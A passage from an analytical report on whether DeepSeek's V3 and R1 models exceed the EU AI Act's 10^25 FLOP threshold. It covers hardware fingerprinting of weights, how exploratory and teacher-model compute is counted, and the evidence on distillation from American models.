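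Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also believed that DeepSeek had deliberately left the compute out of the first R1 paper because the number would have revealed more GPUs than it had acknowledged. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips, which would not require any undisclosed GPUs, but this figure also comes from the company itself.

### Traces of the chips in the published weights

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a new kind of evidence that did not depend on DeepSeek's statements. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* examined the published weights (parameter values) of models from several Chinese companies and worked out which generation of chip had produced them.

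The method uses the random-looking values a model has before training. Software generates them from a number called the seed, and the same seed with the same settings always gives the same values. A GPU divides this work among many parallel threads, and the number of threads determines where in the model each value ends up. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), the H100 (SXM version), H200 and H800 have 132 processing units and use 270,336 threads, while Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 units and use 303,104 or 311,296 threads, respectively.

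Training changes most of these values beyond recognition but leaves a few almost intact, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training data. Others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested it on weights they had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, the best match by chance should reach about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models they matched to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware.

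Unemployment Labs tested V3, and it matched Hopper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both released in April 2026, matched Blackwell, which companies may not export to China without an American licence. The researchers confirmed the V4-Flash match on physical Blackwell chips. They also tested whether V4-Flash could have run on an AMD chip configured to use the same number of processing units, and ruled this out by comparing 377 values on which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. For V4-Pro, they considered AMD very unlikely but could not exclude it.

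The Hopper result for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's account and supports the peak speeds used to calculate V3's compute. If V3 had matched Blackwell, each reported GPU-hour could have included much more computation. But the test cannot distinguish the H800 from the H100 SXM or the H200, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek used banned H100s. The label "H800" in the published results is DeepSeek's own description of the chip.

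Unemployment Labs also acknowledged that the trace shows which chip created the starting values but only suggests that the same type of chip did the training. It does not show where the chips were, how a company got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. R1 began from V3's weights, so the starting values contain no information about the chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning.

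The method also cannot measure how long a model trained. Unemployment Labs estimated that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But it calculated this from the model's active parameters and the stated number of tokens, and it assumed both the utilisation and the length of the run. If the token count were false, the estimate would be wrong too.

An allegation about V4 makes it somewhat easier to believe that DeepSeek would conceal hardware. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs of their use, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Because the allegation concerns a later model and the type of chip, it is weak evidence about how many tokens DeepSeek used in 2024.

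### What a regulator could verify

A regulator could repeat all of these checks. Erben and colleagues examined what more the European Commission could do. The obvious method is to compare an estimate based on hardware with one based on parameters, but they found that it has a large margin of error, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They suggested treating a mismatch as evidence of a breach only if it exceeds a factor of ten or the estimates contradict the developer's other disclosures. DeepSeek would have had to understate V3's compute by only a factor of three to conceal a breach, and a developer who adjusted both inputs would produce no mismatch. Erben and colleagues conceded that the method cannot detect fraud.

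They proposed energy use as a further check, since the Act's documentation rules require a model's known or estimated energy consumption. A regulator could use the electricity figure to estimate the hours of chip time. But if a company has its own data centre in China, that figure would normally come from the company too. Because of the exemption for openly licensed models, a developer that understates its compute to stay below the threshold may also avoid some of the paperwork that could expose it, although the Commission can still request information.

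One could also try to infer a model's compute from its performance. Erben and colleagues suggested using scaling laws to do this in spot checks on models whose reported totals are well below the threshold. The method is hard to apply to V3, which performed better than its reported compute would have led people to expect. The check would have flagged V3, but the reason could be either hidden compute or better training methods. To tell them apart, the regulator would need to know how efficient DeepSeek's methods were, and the best evidence for that is the compute figure in question.

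Governments can also look for the chips through sales records, satellite images or a data centre's power use. The University of Virginia researchers likewise recommended monitoring power consumption, materials and staffing instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model. This works best for very large clusters. An American executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. V3's 2,048 chips had a combined peak of about 4 × 10^18 in 8-bit arithmetic, one twenty-fifth of that threshold. Even 50,000 H100s in one building would have fallen just below it. An agency that found DeepSeek's cluster would learn its capacity, but not how much computing DeepSeek had used for V3.

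Whistleblowers could provide the missing information. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but those protections would probably do little for a DeepSeek engineer in Hangzhou.

Direct measurement would be more reliable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists proposals for secure areas on the chip for verifying what it has run, components that monitor its memory traffic, tamper-proof enclosures, and devices that record the data passing through a cluster's network. All of them require equipment on the chips or in the data centre, which the developer would have to agree to install or a government would have to order. The equipment would also have to be in place before training starts, so it can't be used to check a run that ended in 2024.

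A regulator would have even less information about most models than about V3. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that few developers disclose the hardware they trained on. It noted that DeepSeek, which had described in detail the chips and hours used to train V3, had not disclosed the Chinese-made Ascend chips it has reportedly used since.

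## Would V3 cross the threshold if the excluded experiments were counted?

V3 would probably cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Rough estimates of all the compute behind it, including experiments, run from about 4 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and most are above the threshold. But the European Commission lets providers leave most experiments out of the total, so V3's total for legal purposes is still about a third of the threshold.

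### What DeepSeek left out

The figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* leave out earlier research and ablation experiments. In an ablation, researchers train versions of a model that differ in one component to see what it contributes. Compute used for such tests or for abandoned runs is called exploratory compute.

DeepSeek described some of its ablations, which tested three features of V3: predicting two tokens at a time instead of one, a new way of spreading tokens evenly over the experts, and 8-bit arithmetic. It trained models with and without each feature, at two sizes. The smaller models had about 2.4 billion active parameters and 1.33 trillion training tokens, or 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP per run by the standard approximation. The larger ones had about 20.9 billion active parameters and between 540 and 900 billion tokens, or 0.7 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP per run. If all twelve runs were separate,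 they took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP together, a little under a fifth of V3's pre-training.

That is a minimum, because a paper usually reports the experiments that support its final choices and leaves out most others. The same report mentions tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters without giving the number of training tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips without giving the compute used. V3 would need another 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 10^25, and the published ablations cover less than a tenth of this.

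Interconnects guessed that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the reported compute. With the official training added, the total is 1.0 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The newsletter did not derive the multiplier, but its author works at Ai2, a lab that trains open models, and wrote that such labs try out ideas in thousands of small runs, typically on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so that they rarely waste a full-size run. For one of its own models, Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 versions before it was happy with the method.

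The total depends heavily on the size of these small runs. A thousand runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens each would add only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 4% of V3's compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and about 160 such runs would push V3 over the threshold. Both kinds of run fall within the range Interconnects described.

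### Estimates from other companies' spending

Another approach is to look at how other companies divide their computing budgets. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. They took the spending figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from filings made before the companies went public in January 2026. They used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI, which was about $5 billion in 2024. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

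If V3's pre-training run, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, were the same share of DeepSeek's total compute, that total would be between 1.5 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 crosses the threshold if the run accounts for less than about a third of the total.

The calculation is only an illustration because the shares measure money, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. This is because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to debug. Denain and Wu point this out but do not estimate the effect. The last column of the table below assumes, for the sake of argument, that experiments get half as many operations per dollar as the final run.

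| Source of the share | Final runs as a share of spending | Total for V3 at equal efficiency (FLOP) | Total for V3 if experiments are half as efficient (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (Denain and Wu) | 9.6% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 (Denain and Wu) | 12.3% | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 (Denain and Wu) | 22.6% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| OpenAI, 2024 (The Information) | 75% | 0.44 × 10^25 | 0.39 × 10^25 |

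The last row comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an economics paper that uses a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. The first row covers the same company and year, but training's share is almost eight times as high in the last row. The two sources probably separate research from training differently, since Denain and Wu count only the runs that produced released models. With The Information's ratio, V3 would stay well below the threshold.

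*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) measured compute rather than spending. It found that final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the total compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model, depending on the component and the training phase. If V3's final run took the highest of these shares, its total would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a lower share would make the total larger. But the largest category of Moshi's runs began at five GPU-years, while V3's pre-training took about 300. A lab can repeat a small run more easily than a large one, so Moshi's shares may be too low for a model of V3's size.

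A company's research also serves more than one model. MiniMax's figure includes a video generator, Hailuo 02, that accounted for about 40% of its estimated training costs. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%, although Denain and Wu consider that too low because they could not remove video research from the spending. Similarly, DeepSeek had already tested V3's attention mechanism and type of expert layer in V2, and some of its 2024 research went into reasoning models. There is no obvious way to decide how much of this research to count toward V3.

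DeepSeek's own share isn't known outside the company. At the three shares from Denain and Wu, V3 and its experiments would together have used 12 to 28 million GPU-hours. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 supply about 18 million GPU-hours a year, and the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would supply almost 90 million. DeepSeek could therefore have done this much research, but its hardware doesn't show whether it did.

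### What the Commission counts

The legal total leaves out most of this compute. Under an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers checking a model against the 10^25 presumption should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly changed its parameters. Two kinds of compute outside the final training run therefore count too.

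If a provider trains a model on synthetic data (text generated by another model) that is not public, the compute used to generate it counts, including the compute for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If a model starts from the weights of an earlier model, or merges the weights of several, the compute used to train those weights also counts.

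The Commission then lists examples of compute that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, such as adversarial testing;
- work that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research into more efficient training methods or failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training a parent model whose outputs the provider uses for distillation;
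- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The exemption for experiments that only teach the developers something covers the ablations in V3's report. DeepSeek trained two small models to test whether predicting two tokens at once helped, found that it did, and used the method in V3. No parameters or training examples passed from the small models to V3. If DeepSeek had started V3 from one of them, that model's training compute would have counted.

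The compute used to generate a rejected synthetic sample counts if the provider used other samples generated with it, but not if the whole data-generation experiment failed and the provider discarded the results.

The rest of the annex makes little difference to V3. Providers may estimate the total by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin would raise 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to 4.4 × 10^24 at most. Providers must also count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so V3's 8-bit operations count in full.

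These guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Recital 111 of the Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and one could argue that DeepSeek ran its ablations for this purpose. But the Commission's narrower reading seems more natural, because the recital's examples are all activities that either change the model or make something it trains on.

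### The ledger for V3

The table below applies these rules to V3. "DeepSeek's figure" is the 2.788 million GPU-hours in its report. The sizes are rough estimates. Where DeepSeek gave no hours, they are based on the number and probable length of the training examples.

| Item | In DeepSeek's figure? | Counts under the guidelines? | Rough size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | 3.3–4.1 × 10^24 |
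| Context extension | Yes | Yes | 1.0–1.7 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | below 10^22 |
| Generating the fine-tuning data, including rejected answers | Unclear | Yes | 10^21 – 10^23 |
| Training the models that generated this data | Probably not | No (parent models) | 5 × 10^21 – 2 × 10^23, or up to 2 × 10^24 with an older base model |
| Training the reward model | Unclear | No (auxiliary model) | probably below 10^21 |
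| Published ablations | No | No (human lessons) | 6 × 10^23 |
| Other experiments and abandoned runs | No | No (human lessons) | unknown, perhaps 10^24 – 3 × 10^25 |

The generation of fine-tuning data is the only item the law counts that DeepSeek may have left out. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, it started with answers from an internal R1-series model, which were accurate but long and badly formatted. It then trained specialist models to combine R1's accuracy with a shorter style, had them generate answers, and kept the good ones. For writing and simple questions, it used V2.5, an older chat model, and had people check the answers.

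Generating all this text took little compute compared with pre-training. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, about the same as in R1's later dataset, the final 1.5 million examples would contain 7.5 billion tokens, and generating them would have taken around 10^21 FLOP. Even if DeepSeek had thrown away 99 answers for each one it kept, the total would be about 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of V3's pre-training compute.

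Synthetic data could have added much more compute to the count if DeepSeek had used it in pre-training, which covered 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pre-training text consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data deliberately added. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but the exemption for publicly accessible data covers them.

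DeepSeek's use of an R1-series model creates a gap between the legal total and the compute that shaped V3. V3 gained some of its skill in mathematics and programming from that model's answers, but DeepSeek need not count the compute used to train that model. The gap is small if the internal model was built on V3's base, as the released R1 was, because V3's total already includes the pre-training and omits only the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not say which base it used. If it used an older one, such as V2.5's, the total would also omit that base's pre-training. V2.5's base had 21 billion active parameters and fewer training tokens than V3, so its pre-training used less than 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding all of it would bring V3 to a little over half the threshold.

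### The ledger for R1

DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 excludes the important item, the compute used to train V3's base model. The guidelines count that compute in full because R1 started from the base model's weights.

| Item | In DeepSeek's figure? | Counts under the guidelines? | Rough size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's base model | No | Yes (inherited weights) | 3.3–4.3 × 10^24 |
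| Training R1-Zero | Yes | Arguably not (parent model) | 4 × 10^21 – 10^23 |
| R1's first round of reinforcement learning | Yes | Arguably not (parent model) | below 6 × 10^22, together with the next item |
| R1's final fine-tuning and second round of reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | see above |
| Generating the fine-tuning data, including rejected answers | Yes | Yes | below 10^22 |
| Training the reward models | Unclear | No (auxiliary models) | below 10^21 |
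| Experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model | No | No (human lessons) | not published |

The two "arguably not" entries follow from how DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, not R1-Zero's weights, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it used the resulting model to generate several answers to each of a large set of questions and kept the correct ones. It then returned to V3's base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them drawn from those answers, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

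The released model therefore does not contain the parameters that changed during R1-Zero's training and the first round. Only answers from those stages were carried over to it, which makes this a case of distillation. If the Commission accepts this reading, DeepSeek could leave out most of the compute used to teach R1 to reason, since R1-Zero alone accounts for 69% of the 147,000 GPU-hours.

The exemption hardly matters here, because all of R1's additional training used very little compute compared with V3's training. It would matter for a developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of its base model.

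### Should experiments count?

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving experiments and other "discarded branches" out of the compute count. They argued that such work advances the field more than it improves any single model, much like earlier research that a developer reads about.

Excluding experiments also keeps the compute figure measurable, because a final run has a start, an end and a known set of chips, while research does not. A regulator who included research would have to decide how far back to go. V3 uses an attention mechanism that DeepSeek developed for V2, so V2's experiments would presumably count towards V3, R1 and every later model that uses the mechanism. After a few years, even a small model from an experienced company would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the total would reflect the company's history more than the model's abilities.

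Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) take the opposite view in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They want developers to count everything they spend on the way to the final system. Their main concern is gaming, because if discarded branches don't count, a developer close to a threshold has a reason to label as much of its work as possible as exploratory. They would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can keep either compute or cost low by raising the other.

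They use V3 as one of their examples, arguing that the widely quoted $6 million leaves out the cost of R1, which helped to train V3. The numbers DeepSeek published later weaken this example. R1's additional training cost $294,000, about 5% of V3's, although this excludes R1's failed experiments and a possible separate base model. The loophole still exists, however. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the training of such teacher models, but the final version exempts it.

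Casper and colleagues are less certain about basic research, which they call a grey area. They accept that some ambiguity about which model it belongs to is unavoidable. They mention regulating developers or families of models instead of individual models, which would remove much of the problem, but they do not work out how to do this.

Counting experiments would also raise the totals of V3's competitors. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as V3. With the shares from Denain and Wu, Meta's total would rise to between 1.7 and 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP. V3's total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it would still be about an eleventh of Llama's if the two companies experimented in similar proportions. The current threshold would then cover many more models, so regulators would have good reason to raise it, and V3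 might fall below it again.

Another difficulty is that companies that follow the leaders can skip many of the experiments. According to Denain and Wu, they can do this by reading publications, picking up rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, studying its behaviour, or simply knowing that something is possible. Interconnects expected many teams to build models like OpenAI's o1 for a tenth of what OpenAI had spent, now that they knew it could be done. DeepSeek was one of these followers when it built R1, and it then published its methods, which others could learn from.

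If followers do save this much, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Neither way of counting handles followers well, because a follower can match a leader's model with less counted compute. If only final runs count, the follower's run can be smaller because the leader has already found out what works. Counting experiments too widens the gap, because the leader ran many more of them. A company that copied V3's published recipe could train a similar model with about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and few experiments of its own, so it would stay below 10^25 FLOP under either rule.

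## Did DeepSeek draw on larger models' compute through distillation?

Distillation can reduce the compute needed to train a model, because the student model learns from text that a stronger teacher model wrote. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and passed on much of its skill, the student's own FLOP count understates the compute that produced its abilities. DeepSeek certainly distilled its own models, since an internal R1-series model wrote part of V3's fine-tuning data. Whether it also distilled American models is disputed. There is little public evidence about V3 and R1, and the more detailed evidence concerns later models.

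The original distillation method, from 2015, trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. Today developers usually collect only the teacher's answers, through a paid API, and train the student on those, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

### The accusations of early 2025

On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had relied on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*. OpenAI was more cautious, telling the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model*.

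These were not two independent findings. According to *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025), Sacks was saying that OpenAI had the evidence, which OpenAI did not publish. The University of Virginia researchers also thought it likely that DeepSeek had distilled a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but they inferred this from DeepSeek's incentives and the wide availability of the methods.

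The executive summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), an April report by the US House Select Committee on China, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create "its model", without specifying V3 or R1. The committee's press release of the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on material unlawfully obtained from American models. The summary's wording better reflects what the committee had found.

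### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek replied in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It acknowledged that some of the web pages in V3's pre-training data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model may therefore have learned indirectly from other powerful models. But the company denied deliberately adding OpenAI's output during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training. When the journal's referees also raised the matter, DeepSeek's researchers told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American.

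According to the paper, DeepSeek produced R1's first reasoning examples by having R1-Zero answer thousands of questions several times each and keeping the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, V3 followed their rewrites to convert others, and people checked the results. On this account, the only models used to produce the examples were DeepSeek's own.

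DeepSeek's denials cover only pre-training and R1's reasoning examples, but the fine-tuning data also included writing and factual questions. To score R1's answers for safety, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with "model-generated" responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it did not name the model that wrote the responses. It has not published its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a DeepSeek statement about proprietary datasets licensed from outside suppliers, which could include other models' outputs.

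Questioning DeepSeek's models would not settle whether DeepSeek used distillation. Denain and Wu mention that a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. They consider this weak evidence of distillation, because a model can learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

### The disclosures of 2026

In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the same House committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the memo concerned DeepSeek's work on a successor to R1.

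Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, in breach of its terms of service. The table's estimates of the amount of text assume 5,000 tokens per exchange, roughly the average length of the examples used to fine-tune R1. The true lengths are unknown, and programming sessions can run much longer.

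| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 5,000 per exchange | Relative to V3's 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.005% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.1% |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 65 billion | 0.4% |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sought step-by-step reasoning and inoffensive replies to questions that are politically sensitive in China. It also had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Token counts are a poor measure of this grading, because a grade takes only a few tokens but can determine which of the student model's long answers the training reinforces.

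Anthropic did not link any of these exchanges to V3 or R1, which came out more than a year before the disclosure. It also had a stake in the argument, since it sells Claude and supports export controls. It argued that people had wrongly taken the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the controls were failing. Just Security went further and concluded from the disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of the models of 2026, but for V3 and R1 it is an inference from DeepSeek's later behavior.

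### How much could distillation explain?

Distilled text could not have replaced much of V3's pre-training data. DeepSeek would have needed about 300 million answers of 5,000 tokens each to supply even a tenth of the 14.8 trillion tokens. That is some 2,000 times the number of exchanges Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek. At OpenAI's price for o1 of $60 per million output tokens, the answers would have cost about $89 million, sixteen times the reported cost of training V3. A cheaper teacher model would have reduced that cost, but someone would probably have noticed the traffic.

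Fine-tuning, by contrast, takes little text. V3's fine-tuning examples totaled roughly 7.5 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the pre-training text, and o1 could have written them for about $450,000. R1's main set had about 800,000 examples, so a campaign of 150,000 exchanges could have supplied almost a fifth of a set that size. Such data can have a large effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's outputs, and they reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

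Secret distillation during fine-tuning could have improved V3's or R1's answers, but it could not have given V3's base model its abilities, because that model existed before fine-tuning began. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the base model was already more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems used to train R1-Zero.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy another company's reasoning. Its results in competition mathematics improved greatly during reinforcement learning, although it had no worked solutions to imitate and its answers were scored by fixed rules rather than by another model. This account comes entirely from DeepSeek, but if it is accurate, no other model taught R1-Zero at that stage.

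A teacher model could still have helped before reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Kambhampati, a researcher quoted by Science News, explained that if the right answer is among the model's 15 or so most probable guesses, training can move it to the top. V3's base model may have guessed well partly because its pre-training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in that data. But any developer that crawled the web at about the same time collected similar pages, so those pages can explain only a small part of V3's advantage over rivals that used more compute.

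Opinions differ on how important distillation is to Chinese labs in general. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) argued that it gives a model a very good starting point for learning to reason, but that reinforcement learning brings larger gains and the labs would keep progressing without distillation. Interconnects judged its effects very mixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, however, saw no reason to expect labs with little compute to discover new methods faster than labs with a lot, which makes it more plausible that they keep up by borrowing. For V3 and R1, the evidence mostly supports indirect borrowing through the web, and any deliberate distillation of American models probably happened during fine-tuning.

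### Counting the teacher's compute

Even if DeepSeek had admitted to distilling an American model, a regulator would have had to decide how much of that model's compute to add to V3's total. No one has accused DeepSeek of distilling Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but it can serve as an example because its size is public and Erben and colleagues estimated its pre-training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

If Llama had written all 7.5 billion tokens of V3's fine-tuning answers, at two operations per parameter per token, the sum would be

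2 × (405 × 10^9) × (7.5 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP

Training Llama took about 6,000 times as much. V3's total therefore depends almost entirely on whether the teacher's training counts:

| What counts from the teacher | Addition (FLOP) | V3's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating the answers used | 6 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating 100 answers for each one used | 6 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
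| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |

The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher model, so distillation adds almost nothing to V3's total.

Counting the teacher's training compute in full would put even small models over regulatory thresholds. A one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a few thousand of Llama's answers would be assigned Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the EU's threshold. If AI-written web pages counted as well, almost every recent language model would be assigned the compute of several larger ones. A regulator could instead count only a share of the teacher's compute, in proportion to how much of the teacher's output the student trained on. But a popular model generates far more text for its customers than any student trains on, so the share would usually be tiny.

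### Closing the gap

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) treat distillation as part of the wider problem that developers can get more capable models without crossing a compute threshold. They describe four ways to do this and propose a remedy for each.

| Method | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of an existing model | new general abilities once it exceeds about 15% of the original training compute | count fine-tuning above 15% |
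| Reusing a trained model as a teacher, including distillation | up to about 10 times less training compute | regulate students of teachers above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | 20% to 76% less training compute | lower the EU's threshold to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Spending more compute on each answer | about 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | convert the extra into training compute and add it |

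The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a 2% reduction, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%. They meant the rule for the United States, since the EU already counts fine-tuning.

R1 is an awkward case for the rule. Training R1 from V3's base model added about 1.5% to the compute, a tenth of what the rule requires, but greatly improved the model's results in mathematics. A small change in average prediction error is a poor guide to how much a particular skill has changed.

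R1 also performs better because it uses more compute on each answer, writing out a long chain of reasoning. If it used 1,000 times as much compute on a hard question as a model that answered directly, the proposed conversion would multiply its 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by about 100 and put it above even the American threshold of 10^26. But the result would vary with the question and with how long a user let the model reason. Pistillo and Villalobos call their conversion purely illustrative and note that the exchange rate differs between tasks. They also point out that expensive answers make a model harder to sell widely, which limits the incentive to avoid a threshold by relying on compute at answer time.

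*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that, because of such problems, regulators should keep training thresholds for a first screening and regulate the use of models separately. Regulating use would be difficult with V3 and R1, because anyone can download them and run them on private hardware, where rules for commercial providers have less force.

The simpler of the two remedies for distillation is to regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. New York's legislature included a clause on distilled models in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. This approach would also cover a developer that trained a very large teacher, kept it private and sold only a smaller student, provided that the authorities checked unreleased models. Safety is another argument for it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a student can acquire a teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

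However, such a rule would cover many weak models. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found the technique in wide use among that year's frontier models. The rule would treat a small student the same as its teacher, even though the student may be far less capable.

The alternative is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, which in the EU would mean 10^24 FLOP. A factor of ten is at the high end of the evidence. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plotted, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Those experiments also used the teacher's full probabilities, which hold more information than the text a paying customer receives. If distillation had saved DeepSeek 60%, V3 would have needed 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP without it instead of 3.4 × 10^24,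 still just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the saving had been tenfold, V3 would have needed 3.4 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design the experiments to measure such savings.

The two remedies would treat V3 differently. If the rule covered models distilled from teachers trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, V3's status would depend on the disputed question of whether it was distilled from an American model above that level, since DeepSeek's own teacher models were probably all below it. A 10^24 FLOP threshold for distilled models would cover V3 based on what DeepSeek itself has reported, at least if learning from a model of similar size counts as distillation. But it would also cover most other models above 10^24 FLOP, because their developers also train on model-written answers.

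At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a number they considered manageable. They conceded that the number could grow quickly because distillation is cheap, citing Orca, a model that a team of six built from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

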